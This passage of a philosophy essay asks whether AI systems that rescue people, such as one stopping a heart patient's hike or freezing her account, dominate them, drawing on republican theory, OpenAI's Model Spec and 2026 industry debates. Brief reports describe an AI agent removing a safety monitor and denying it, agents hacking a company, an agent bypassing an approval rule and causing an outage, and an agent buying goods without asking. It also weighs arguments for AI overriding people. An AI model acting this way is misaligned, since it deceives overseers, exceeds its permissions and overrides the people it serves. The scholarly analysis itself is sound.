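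Republicans can soften the second option by saying that disconnecting the system would make Mara freer in one respect, without accepting that the regulator may disconnect it against her will. The dilemma also matters less if she can cancel the service whenever she likes, because continuing to use it is then some evidence that she is in control. The dilemma is hardest to escape if she has given up the ability to cancel and is glad she did.

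Harbour doesn't side with Carter and Kramer either, and concludes that neither theory explains the liberty that people lose under domination.

Goldwater tries to explain that loss without republicanism. A prisoner who never touches the walls of his cell is still unfree, because the walls always restrict what he can do. By the same reasoning, the ordinance interferes with Goodin and Jackson before any constable arrives. Goldwater argues that a slave-owner's hold over a slave is also actual interference, so no slave-owner can avoid interfering with his slaves.

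If Goldwater is right, an AI rescuer can reduce someone's freedom without ever intervening, even if freedom is defined as non-interference. If the system would stop any payment above £2,000 to a stranger, that rule restricts Mara every day, even if she never tries to make such a payment. But the comparison with a wall is weaker if the system could stop the payment but never would, because a wall stops anyone who walks into it, while the gentle giant stops nobody. So the claim that Mara has lost no freedom is plausible only if the system would let her go ahead whatever she tried to do, and would still do so after a change of software or owner.

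### Whether it would be bad to live under a perfect ruler

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, allows that a friendly superintelligence might dominate people, as Sparrow argued, and asks whether this would be so bad. The answer matters because Sparrow's argument concerns the best outcome people could hope for. Luck compares this to a flight whose worst outcome is a fatal crash and whose best is a hijacking that everyone survives after a few traumatic days. People could decide not to board without knowing the odds. But if living under a friendly superintelligence would be good, people have to weigh that against the risk of disaster.

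Luck tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne thinks such a being must also be good, because it would know which action was best and no irrational influence could stop it from taking that action. Luck's test only requires that God could intervene in the world, even if he never does.

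Sparrow's reasons seem to apply equally to this God. However good God was, and however often he consulted people, they couldn't overthrow him or look him in the eye as equals. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Luck expects this to trouble people who would like God to exist, including some who don't believe in him. Luck suggests they give up the assumption that people ought to want complete freedom.

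The comparison also casts doubt on Sparrow's suggestion that a system unable to want to harm people might not be an agent. Luck replies that a perfectly good God couldn't want to do evil either, yet philosophers don't usually deny that God is an agent. Similarly, most people are unable to want to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

People who already hope that there is no God can accept the conclusion that Luck expects others to resist. Others might welcome God because he would be perfect, which is not a reason to build an imperfect AI that resembles him. Unlike God, an AI would also depend on people to train it, pay for its computing and decide when to update it.

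### Two futures and the idea of optimal freedom

Luck supports his suggestion with a story about two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps humanity develop technologies that change people profoundly. Despite the system's efforts, people become decadent. Afraid of losing their luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In one future, the system can act against human interests and stops the attack. In the other, it can't, and humanity eventually destroys or dominates all other sentient life.

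Luck thinks the future with the intervention is clearly better, although humanity is less free in it. He concludes that people should want optimal freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when interfering is right. This standard wouldn't allow the system to prevent every wrong. Luck thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, because the benefit wouldn't justify the loss of freedom, but right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette.

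These examples all involve harm to someone else. Mill defended the right to take risks with one's own life, but he also thought society could stop people from harming others. The aliens and the child have not agreed to be harmed, whereas Mara is the only person likely to suffer if her heart fails on a mountain. So Luck's story may justify stopping her from attacking a neighbour, but it doesn't justify blocking her hike. In a footnote, Luck suggests people should want whatever degree of paternalism is warranted. This leaves open how much is warranted, which Mill, Feinberg and Conly disagree about.

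The examples also differ in whether they require domination. In the cigarette case, police and courts can intervene under laws that bind them too. In the alien story, an unchecked superintelligence seems necessary only because all of humanity has gone wrong and nobody else is strong enough to stop it. Few of the problems an AI rescuer would deal with are like this.

### Parents and children

Luck also finds support in Anca Gheaus (2021), who argues that parents can't raise children without some power to interfere in ways that the children don't control. A society could abolish that power only by sacrificing more important things, including adequate care and the intimacy between parents and children. Gheaus still thinks parents should choose the "least dominating child-rearing arrangement" available. Luck takes parenting as an everyday example of domination that is sometimes acceptable.

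Luck accepts the objection that children's mental capacities make them vulnerable in ways that adults are not, which may justify benevolent domination of children but not of adults. He notes that someone could argue that humans are too immature to govern themselves compared with God or a superintelligence, but says he isn't making that argument. The example of parents therefore shows only that domination isn't wrong in every case, and it doesn't directly support dominating Mara.

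Childhood also ends, and good parents prepare their children to manage without them. A system that supervised Mara at 58 as if she were six would not prepare her for independence, and it might leave her less able to manage alone.

Gheaus's condition is more useful for judging an AI rescuer than the comparison between adults and children is. If even a small child should be cared for in the least dominating way, an adult has at least as strong a claim to such care. A company that wants its system to be able to freeze Mara's account would have to explain why a warning, or a delay she can cancel, wouldn't protect her well enough.

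### Knowing that the ruler is the right kind

Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply to Luck in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*. They consider his approach highly problematic if people understand how a superintelligent AI works, and even more so if people don't.

Luck faces difficulties whether or not engineers understand the system. If they understand it well, they know that its idea of the right reasons came from particular training data and design decisions, which makes it much less like God. If they don't, they can't tell whether it would interfere only for the right reasons. Luck accepts domination only on that condition, and a long record of good behaviour might not be enough to establish it.

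Luck claims that if building a friendly superintelligence would be bad, the loss of freedom wouldn't be the reason, provided that the system really tried to give people as much freedom as it should. He doesn't claim that building one would be good, and he isn't particularly confident that it would be the right kind of agent. Someone could accept his argument and still oppose every AI rescuer that anyone knows how to build.

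### What it costs to hold back

People die or suffer when a capable AI rescuer holds back, a harm that arguments for restraint can obscure. If the system may not call an ambulance without prior permission, someone who never got round to giving it may die at home while the system records her pulse. If it may not delay a payment, a pensioner may lose his savings to a fraudster the system had already identified. The burden on the helper does not justify holding back here, so people who want such restrictions should be prepared to state how much preventable harm they would accept in exchange.

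A count of deaths isn't enough to answer that question, as two imaginary rules show. Suppose a system has ten million customers, and 1,000 of them a year collapse alone without having left instructions. If an ambulance would save one in five of these people, a rule that required prior permission to call an ambulance would lead to 200 deaths a year. Suppose also that customers with heart disease insist on 10,000 steep hikes a year after hearing the risks, and that each hike carries a 2% chance of death. A rule against blocking hikes would also lead to 200 deaths a year.

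The same number of people die under each rule, but the hiking rule protects far more liberty. The ambulance rule protects only the few unconscious people who would have refused help, and the system could protect most of them by asking in advance. The hiking rule protects 10,000 decisions by competent adults who know the risks. For each death it prevented, the system would have to stop 49 hikers who would have come home safely. Someone can reasonably reject the ambulance rule and keep the hiking rule, but they have to accept that some hikers will die as a result.

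The harm from a restriction also depends on what the system may still do. If warnings, emergency beacons and faster rescue halved the danger of each hike, the rule against blocking would lead to 100 deaths instead of 200. The system's mistakes can also do harm. An ambulance sent to a false alarm may arrive late for someone else, and a family may lose the flat they were about to rent if the system wrongly blocks a payment. These harms reduce the benefit of letting the system act, even without counting any loss of liberty.

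Liberty can be a reason for an AI to intervene as well as a reason to hold back. Death ends all of a person's options, so on Kramer's definition a rescue preserves a great many freedoms. Suppose that Mara would otherwise live for another 20 years and has a 2% chance of dying on Saturday's hike. On average, the hike then shortens her life by about 146 days and removes everything she could have done in that time. Someone who only wanted to maximise her future options would lock her in for the day.

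Carter and Kramer don't have to accept that recommendation, because a measure of freedom doesn't determine who may make trade-offs with it. Mara can decide to risk many future Saturdays for this one. But to say that the decision is hers, they also need a principle about authority, such as Feinberg's or Enoch's.

Societies already accept some preventable deaths for the sake of other things. Carter and Shnayderman point out that barriers at pedestrian crossings could prevent drivers from hitting people there, but that the low risk and the high cost of barriers justify leaving them out. Defenders of liberty can make a similar argument about AI rescuers, as long as they revise it when the facts change. If a better system could prevent 2,000 deaths a year instead of 200, the same restriction would allow ten times as many preventable deaths. But the abilities that made the system better at rescuing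 people might also give it more power over them, which could strengthen the reasons for the restriction.

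## Who holds the power when an AI system helps

If an AI system can freeze Mara's bank account, the power over her money might lie with the system itself, the company that writes its rules, or a government that can give the company orders. Who holds that power matters more to some positions than to others. Republicans need to find an agent that could interfere at will. Kantians object to dependence on another person's choice, so if nobody's choice lay behind the freeze, they would have to treat it like a flood that closed the bank. On the consent view, a helper wrongs Mara by replacing her judgment with its own, so the helper must be capable of judgment. The question matters least to defenders of pure negative liberty, because they mainly ask how likely other people are to stop her, whoever those people are.

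### An argument for automated decisions

Sparks and Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that people who worry about domination should welcome software that takes decisions away from officials. They use "rule by automation" to mean any system that replaces human discretion in applying the law, such as a camera that tickets drivers who run red lights. They start from a familiar weakness in the rule of law, which is that officials have to apply the laws, and an official who decides whether a law covers someone's case has some power over that person.

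Pettit thinks this discretion is harmless if people can contest the decision, have good reason to trust the official, share equal influence over the law, and can accept the reasons behind it. Sparks and Jayaram disagree, citing the rule that police may search someone on "reasonable suspicion". This rule is so vague that, even if it met all of Pettit's conditions, the authorities would often defer to the officer's own reading of it. Sparks and Jayaram suspect that anyone who has gone through such a search will agree that the officer had power over them.

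Software seems to avoid the problem. Sparks and Jayaram argue that it has no will or intentions, so it can't dominate anyone on Pettit's definition. It also applies its rules consistently, so people can learn them and plan around them. Its decisions don't depend on mood, so nobody has to flatter it.

One objection is that software carries out the wishes of whoever installed it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that a general rule laid down in advance is still better than a fresh decision in every case, but they accept that most republicans would want more, so they add conditions. The people's representatives, or officials they appoint, should put the system in place. Citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and the system should give weight only to factors that everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram imagine a bank whose loan algorithm meets none of these conditions, and conclude that it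 would simply carry out the bankers' wishes.

Mara's system is more like the bank's algorithm than the traffic camera, because a private company built it and she had no vote on its rules. So even if the system has no will of its own, Sparks and Jayaram's argument doesn't show that she is free of domination.

### Whether the software could dominate her

The claim that software has no will is also less certain for AI systems than it was for traffic cameras. In a footnote about blame, Sparks and Jayaram allow that a highly advanced AI might have "something equivalent to a will", though in 2022 they thought this was far from their concerns.

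Pettit sets a fairly low bar for agency. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He distinguishes agents that follow ready-made plans for a limited set of situations from agents that work out new plans as situations arise. A watch that calls an ambulance whenever Mara's pulse stops has one ready-made plan. If her phone is dead and a system finds the mountain hut where she has booked a bed, then emails the warden to ask him to look for her on the east path, it is working out a new plan. Pettit is writing about people and groups, but his test doesn't obviously exclude such a system.

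Pettit requires that a dominator know about its power, which has an odd result for software. If a misconfigured permission lets Mara's system freeze her account, but neither the system nor anyone at the company has noticed, then on Pettit's view nobody yet dominates her through that permission. If the system then checks its tools and discovers that it can freeze the account, it may begin to dominate her, although nothing about Mara or her bank has changed. Pettit can reply that domination was already likely before the discovery, which was a reason to fix the permission.

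Pettit requires awareness because an agent can't direct a power it doesn't know about. It is debatable whether a system that can list its permissions is aware of them in his sense, but a system that can list a tool and decide when to use it can direct that power, and whether it has feelings about the tool seems irrelevant.

The harder requirement is that the system could interfere *at will*. If it did only what its instructions specified, the will behind its actions would belong to whoever wrote the instructions. But AI companies now want their systems to do more. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Sparks and Jayaram valued software because it removed discretion, and a system designed to use judgment restores it.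 An instruction such as "Intervene if the customer seems to be in danger" is at least as vague as "reasonable suspicion", and the software now interprets it.

Systems also sometimes act against their makers' wishes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) mentions another incident, in which autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither agent was trying to rescue anybody, so these incidents are weak evidence of how often a helper would meddle, but they show that a company's control over its systems can fail. If Mara's system could break its instructions and nobody could stop it, the system itself would hold some of the power over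 her.

### Whether Mara ranks below anyone

The political philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified what people object to. According to Pettit's reply, Kolodny thinks they object to subordination, which means standing below another person in a social hierarchy. A person can be subordinated because the superior has power over them, has more power over third parties, or enjoys more regard for no good reason. On Kolodny's view, only natural persons can subordinate one another, and he calls it "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body such as a company.

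Sparks and Jayaram use Kolodny's work to support automation. Kolodny writes favourably of inherited laws, which he calls rule by the "dead hand of the past", because the living have no continuing social relations with the dead and so can't be their inferiors. Software can't be anyone's social superior either, so Sparks and Jayaram think egalitarians should prefer it to officials who might be.

On this view, neither the AI system nor the company that runs it can rank above Mara. Individual people at the company might, but Kolodny also requires a real relationship in which the people involved are aware of the difference in power. The chief executive does not meet this condition, having never heard of Mara. The helpline employee who can unfreeze her account is a more plausible superior. They both know he can do this, which is why she laughs at his joke about hikers. Even then, Kolodny thinks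 such an inequality is less objectionable if it is brief, easy to escape or limited to one part of life.

Pettit accepts that subordination is a separate wrong, but denies that it is what republicans were trying to describe. He argues that the subjects of a master or despot complained mainly about his power over them, rather than the rank that came with it. This seems right for Mara. If a company with no visible staff froze her account, she would be unable to pay her rent even though she had no superior to resent.

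Software can also affect people's standing relative to one another. Sparks and Jayaram discuss Dorothea Gädeke's example of a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower men as well as women, but he would face effective punishment for attacking a man. Gädeke concludes that he doesn't dominate the men, because domination depends on the unequal standing that society gives to men and women. If she is right, domination may not need a dominator. Suppose the company's terms let the system override customers in debt but not customers with savings. Those terms would give Mara a lower standing than her neighbour, even if the system had no will and never used the power.

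### The company behind the system

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, says that the companies that develop AI hold much of the power. He studies the algorithms that choose advertisements and social media posts. These shape what people do and think for the benefit of the algorithms' creators, whom users have little or no way to hold to account. He says users lack what Pettit calls "antipower", meaning reciprocal power over those who have power over them.

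Hamilton doesn't think this contradicts Sparks and Jayaram. He points out that they accept the bank case, and says he is identifying the conditions under which automation threatens freedom. He disagrees with them mostly about which examples are typical. Sparks and Jayaram have in mind public systems under democratic control, while Hamilton describes products that companies already sell.

One of Hamilton's examples fits his theory badly. A man shopping for an engagement ring has to browse in private mode so that advertisements for rings don't appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. Hamilton presents this as an algorithm constraining someone's behaviour without interfering. But he also holds that interference is unjust only when it is more or less intentional, and advertisers don't intend to spoil the surprise. The example works better as evidence that people adapt to systems they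 can't control, as Mara would by paying cash for her hiking boots.

A company that runs an AI rescuer meets Pettit's conditions more easily than the software does. He counts corporate bodies as agents because their members can agree on goals, form judgments and settle on plans. The company knows what its system can do because it wrote the terms of service and decides what goes into each update. Its power lasts as long as Mara remains a customer. Whether it dominates her also depends on what would happen if it used that power against her.

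Sometimes more than one company holds the power. An insurer might build Mara's app on a model rented from an AI developer. The developer decides what the model will never do, and within those limits the insurer decides when the app should step in. A promise from either company wouldn't bind the other.

Automation can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible for how this power is used. Sparks and Jayaram point out that people can hold human officials responsible in a way they can't hold software responsible. Someone who has been treated unfairly can resent the judge or police officer, who will often feel that resentment and may act differently. People can criticise a program, but it makes little sense to resent one. They can blame its designers instead, but the further the designers are from a decision, the more easily they can claim, sometimes truthfully, that they didn't foresee it.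 If Mara misses her rent because her account was wrongly frozen, there may be nobody who decided to freeze it or who feels responsible.

### OpenAI's published rules on unrequested help

AI companies have begun to publish the rules they train their systems to follow. OpenAI's document, the *Model Spec* (2025), described human safety and human rights as paramount and listed "red-line" principles for severe harms such as acts of violence. The company reorganised it on October 29, 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

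Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the two values most relevant to rescue. A model should support human agency by making people better able to understand their situation and run their own lives. It should also act with care, which means considering how its work affects people, respecting social and professional norms, and being dependable. Care in this sense gives an AI system a reason to notice that Mara is ill, but doesn't by itself authorise it to manage her illness.

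*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". In OpenAI's example, a user is about to send an angry email that she might regret on reflection. The model may raise this and help her think it over, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision "as a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz takes OpenAI's position to be that the AI should warn people that they are being foolish and then let them go ahead.

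This is close to the consent view. It rules out using a forecast to overrule Mara while she can still answer, and on that reading a system that followed the Spec would warn her about the hike and let her go. But the angry email is an easy case, because she can apologise on Monday. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so the model doesn't learn from them how to handle hard cases. A payment that would make Mara lose her flat would have been a better test.

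The Spec also determines who may change a rule. OpenAI writes it and sets the outer limits. Developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. According to Mowshowitz, the Spec is the only source of "root-level" instructions, which developers and users cannot override. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context can implicitly override weaker guidelines. Constantin reports that most of the rules are adjustable defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection.

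Mara would therefore have real control over much of what such a system does. But OpenAI decides which rules are adjustable, and it can move a rule from one level to another. In October it changed the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from a root-level rule to one that users can override. The change may make little practical difference, but users had no vote on it. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new balance. That gives people a chance to be heard, but not the power to contest a decision, which Sparks and Jayaram require.

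Another new section instructs the model to support human oversight and correction, including attempts to shut it down. This makes the system less likely to hold power of its own, but it does much less to limit the power of whoever corrects it. A perfectly obedient system would resolve Sparrow's worry about an AI master, while Hamilton's worry about the company would remain.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. A company instils both rules and character by training, and Mara can enforce neither, so republicans need not prefer rules just because the kindly master also has a good character. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. If a model broke one of the Spec's rules, the published rule would help Mara show that something had gone wrong,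 but she would still need someone with the power to put it right.

### When a user seems to be in danger

A rule against substituting a helper's judgment for the person's is hardest to keep in emergencies. OpenAI's statements about people in distress describe several kinds of help, some of which give the company more power than others.

The mildest kind of help changes only what the model tells the user. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, written when GPT-5 was a current model, describes a person who has not slept for two nights and says he can drive around the clock because he is invincible. OpenAI planned an update that would make ChatGPT explain the dangers of sleep deprivation and recommend that he rest before doing anything else. It also planned to make emergency services easier to reach. Both measures add to the man's options and leave him to decide whether to rest or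 call for help.

Another kind of help depends on noticing signs that people haven't volunteered. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes changes to the Spec under which the model should respect users' real-world relationships and pay closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk. This attention produces knowledge that somebody could later use to interfere, even though the attention itself isn't interference. A person who knows that a system checks for such signals may also choose her words more carefully.

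The company can also act on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that the company trains ChatGPT to set limits when a conversation moves towards threats or real-world planning of harm, uses systems to detect potential risks, and takes action when someone violates its policies. This mostly concerns harm to other people, where Mill would allow society to intervene. But the company writes the policy, looks for violations and decides what to do about them. It consults psychologists, psychiatrists, and experts in civil liberties and law enforcement, whose advice may improve its decisions but doesn't give users any control over them.

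Alerting a relative or the police goes further than any warning on a screen, because the user can't take the message back. If the system misread a bleak joke and told Mara's sister that Mara seemed suicidal, a correction the next morning would not undo the effects. If it alerted the police, they might come to her door with powers the company doesn't have.

Whoever sets the threshold for an alert has a great deal of power. Suppose a system scores how likely a customer who has stopped moving is to need an ambulance. In a year, 20,000 customers score above 80%, and another 60,000 score between 50% and 80%, with an average of 65%. If the company lowers the threshold from 80% to 50% and the scores are accurate, the system will send ambulances to 60,000 more people, of whom 39,000 need one and 21,000 don't. The lower threshold may well be better. But a few employees could make the change in an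 afternoon, and it would affect every patient waiting for an ambulance, including people who had never used the product.

### Governments that can direct the system

A government could take the decision about whom to help away from the company, which would still run the software. Parliament might pass a law requiring a health agency to set the threshold after public hearings and giving people a way to complain. This would be close to the automation that Sparks and Jayaram defend.

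But public control needs more than elections. Sparks and Jayaram explain that Pettit requires citizens to have both influence over government and some say in its direction. Equal votes provide influence, but representatives with different mandates bargain with one another, and the result may not reflect the priorities of the electorate as a whole. Pettit would therefore restrict representatives to reasons that every citizen can accept, and let individuals and groups contest their decisions. An ambulance threshold that favoured marginal constituencies would fail this test even if a majority had voted for it.

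Kolodny agrees with Pettit that states can dominate people too. In Pettit's example, a local council would dominate some residents if it could discriminate against people in one part of town. A government with access to an AI rescuer could do this more easily and less visibly. The system that watches for heart attacks would already have access to customers' bank accounts and messages, so the government might order the company to hold payments to a protest fund "for the customer's protection", or to report which customers had recently talked about leaving their husbands.

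Hamilton doubts that national governments can control these companies, because they operate across borders and innovate faster than regulators can respond. He criticises Jamie Susskind, whose book *The Digital Republic* also applies republican ideas to technology, for concentrating on national rules. Hamilton thinks this leaves the companies, and the people who use their platforms from abroad, much room to act with impunity. At the United Nations Security Council in September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for international oversight of powerful AI (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). An international body would be harder for a company to evade, but it would also be harder for Mara to reach than her national government, where she can at least write to her member of parliament.

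These powers can coexist. If the company were free to freeze Mara's account and the government were free to order it to, both would dominate her. Giving a ministry control over the company would reduce the company's discretion, but if nobody could contest the ministry's orders, the ministry would dominate her instead.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should hand to AI. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on November 25, reported that some Anthropic employees had come to think that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI can prevent disasters or keep people from harming themselves better than any person can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational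 or even unethical.

Mills connected this view with past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a New York Times interview that February, Amodei favoured turning decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, which is close to Enoch's idea of sovereignty. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

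Executives at rival companies had already taken the other side, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future", and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". According to The Straits Times, he also considered the possibility that curing cancer would require giving up "all agency and control and voice in the future", and called that "a terrible sales pitch".

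Amodei replied on the day the report appeared, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". His reply depends on a distinction that Mills (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but has more mixed views on letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where more autonomy for AI could save many lives. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

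His distinction is useful, but an AI rescuer doesn't fit neatly on either side. A self-driving car decides how to get Mara to the trailhead after she has decided to go there. If it refused to take her because of her heart, it would be making a different kind of decision, even though its task would still be driving. Scale can also turn a task into something like government. Calling an ambulance for one unconscious woman is a task, but setting the threshold that determines when millions of people get one is closer to health policy, even if the same software does both. People would most want a rescuer in the "life-critical" cases that Amodei mentioned in February, and its mistakes would harm them most in those same cases.

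Castro suggests that the two sides may be closer in practice than their rhetoric implies, since Altman's comments resemble Amodei's stated position. Both executives argued about whether humans or AI systems should be in control, but said much less about which humans. If Mara's system obeyed every instruction from a company that she could neither vote out nor take to court, humans would fully control it, but Mara would not be among them. OpenAI addressed this issue elsewhere, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it rejected a future in which control over AI is "concentrated in the hands of a few".

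## How people could keep control over the help they receive

Mara can't vote out the company that runs her system, and its promises may last only until the next update. She would have more control if nobody could withhold the money she lives on, if she could change helpers, or if the system needed her permission to act. Limiting what it can see would also help, and training it to keep her options open might too.

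### A payment without conditions

Welfare offices can free poor people from dependence on rich benefactors, but republicans worry that officials then gain similar power over them. Taylor explains that if a benefit has conditions, someone must check whether claimants meet them and stop the money if they don't. An official who decides whether Mara has looked hard enough for work could use that power to collect bribes, or to punish people whose way of life he dislikes. Rights of appeal reduce this discretion, but Taylor doubts that they can eliminate it. According to research Taylor cites, each dollar of state aid also displaces 50 to 73 cents of private charity, so someone who falls out with the welfare office has fewer other sources of help.

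Pettit and Lovett therefore favour an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of wealth or work, so nobody has to judge whether Mara deserves it. Pettit (2007) adds in *A Republican Right to a Basic Income?* that if the right is universal, people who rely on the money don't have to claim it as "a class apart".

With a basic income, an AI rescuer would also have nothing to decide about Mara's rent. She wouldn't need to hide her hiking boots from the AI, because a monthly payment requires no information about her spending. Kantians could accept the payment as a public entitlement. The consent view also gives little reason to object, since Mara decides how to spend the money.

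The main practical obstacle is cost. Taylor calculates that if the United States had turned all its public social spending except health care into a basic income in 2013, each person would have received about $5,600. The poverty threshold for a single person under 65 was about $12,000. He also cites the economist James Tobin's rule that a basic income worth a given percentage of average income raises the average tax rate by the same number of percentage points. If taxes already take 20%, a basic income at 60% of the average would bring the rate to 80%. In 2016, 77% of Swiss voters rejected a generous scheme. Even where a scheme passed, voters could later bring the conditions back. Writing the scheme into the constitution would make that harder, but the scheme would also be harder to adopt.

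Payments also wouldn't get Mara an ambulance when she collapses, or stop the system from freezing the account they go into. Equal payments ignore the extra costs of heart disease, and a supplement for sick people would require someone to decide who is sick. A state could also provide a service equally, by giving every resident a monitor that calls an ambulance when their pulse stops. Nobody would then choose who receives the service, although its designers would still decide what counts as an emergency.

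### Choosing among helpers

Taylor offers republicans an alternative to both the welfare office and the basic income. He compares charity to a labour market. Workers put up with less from an employer when they can leave for another, and a benefactor likewise has little power over people who can easily get help elsewhere.

Taylor gives George Pullman's company town as an example of a place where people couldn't control the help they received. Pullman allowed no rival charities there. He also controlled worship without closing the town's one church, by setting the rent so high that the building stood empty except for a few years when Presbyterians used it.

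In Taylor's competitive model, the state pays for much of the help but leaves most of the work to rival private charities. Three conditions keep any of them from becoming another Pullman:

- **Exit:** recipients can leave one charity for another, if necessary with vouchers to help them move.
- **Information:** the state publishes what each charity offers and whom it accepts.
- **No collusion:** competition law stops charities from agreeing on how much to give or whom to help.

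Where there are still too few charities, the state provides help itself, as one option among several.

Taylor takes the ban on collusion so far that he would want the authorities to watch local soup kitchens that merged to save money. He contrasts his model with Herbert Hoover's plans in the 1920s for private welfare groups to coordinate under expert leadership and stop duplicating one another's work. Taylor sees Hoover's plans as Pullman's system on a national scale. Goodin saw good reasons to give each task to one helper, but if a single efficient AI system looked after everyone, recipients would have nowhere else to go.

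Suppose Mara can choose among five AI assistants. She can cancel one in a minute, but switching is hard if the old company keeps its ten years of records to itself, because the new assistant won't know about her heart, her debts or the paths she likes. A law could require the company to hand over those records. It could also forbid an assistant with access to her bank account from interfering with payments to its competitors.

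Good information would be harder to get, because Mara can't easily find out how an assistant behaves in an emergency she has never had. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI assistants can disempower people, proposes standard tests that would let users compare models. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) already tests how well assistants support users' agency. In one part, a simulated student asks for guidance on a problem but not the answer, and a model scores well if it gives real help and leaves the student to work out the rest. In a similar test, testers could present the same hundred risky hikes to all five assistants and publish how many each one blocked.

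The ban on collusion might not achieve much, because all five assistants could run on models from one or two developers. If each assistant independently had a 10% chance of refusing to plan steep hikes for people with heart disease, all five would refuse in only one case in 100,000. If they shared one model and the refusal came from that model, all five would refuse in one case in ten. With two independent models, they would all refuse in one case in a hundred. All five assistants could therefore refuse Mara even if the companies had made no agreement that the authorities could punish. A public assistant would give her an alternative only if it followed different rules.

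Competition may also reward the wrong qualities, because customers will often choose an app for how pleasant it is. *Who's in Charge?* warns that AI systems optimised for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their long-term empowerment. Mara also cannot switch providers while she is unconscious.

Taylor designed his model to satisfy republicans, and he doesn't claim it is better overall than a basic income. Kantians would still object if Mara's survival depended on charities choosing to help her. Taylor admits that a market could neglect unpopular people, such as sex offenders, and suggests protecting them with rules against discrimination and more public provision.

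### Permission and the power to withdraw it

Rules about permission fit the consent view most directly, because they let Mara decide about particular acts. Asking her at the time gets her current answer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator, which can use websites for people, to find cheap eggs nearby. Without asking him first, it bought a dozen with his card for about $31.

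*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) calculates how many times a system should ask a person to confirm an instruction. Suppose a person choosing between two options names the wrong one 10% of the time. If the system obeys immediately, it does the right thing in 90% of cases. If it asks her to confirm, and starts again whenever her answers differ, each round has an 81% chance of two right answers and a 1% chance of two wrong ones, so the system eventually does the right thing in about 98.8% of cases (81 out of 82). A second confirmation would raise this to 99.9%, but if each step of waiting makes success worth 1% less, one confirmation is best.

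The calculation assumes that each mistake is independent of the last, but someone who believes a fraudster will confirm a payment as readily as she ordered it. Answering questions also takes attention, and Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people employed to check automated recommendations come to accept them without much scrutiny.

Advance instructions still apply when Mara can't answer and the law's emergency exception would otherwise leave the decision to her helper. But they can become outdated or give a system more authority than she intended. Wang and colleagues identified 12 kinds of failure in 695 reported incidents involving AI agents, including permission for one purpose gradually extending to others. In one case, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a service in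 mainland China offline for about 13 hours. If Mara gives her system access to her bank account to dispute a bill, that access should expire when the dispute ends.

Mara can also bind herself in advance, as she did by telling the system to hold large payments for a day. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, explains when such an arrangement becomes domination on Pettit's theory. In one example, Bob doesn't dominate Andrea by keeping the keys to her alcohol cupboard on her terms, but he would if he kept them because she annoyed him or because he thought it was good for her. The hold on Mara's payment must therefore end after a day, even if the system still judges the payment foolish.

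Revoking such a rule also needs a delay, or a fraudster could talk Mara into cancelling it on the spot. A day's notice would often be enough to stop him, but a year's notice would keep her under the rule for a year after she had rejected it.

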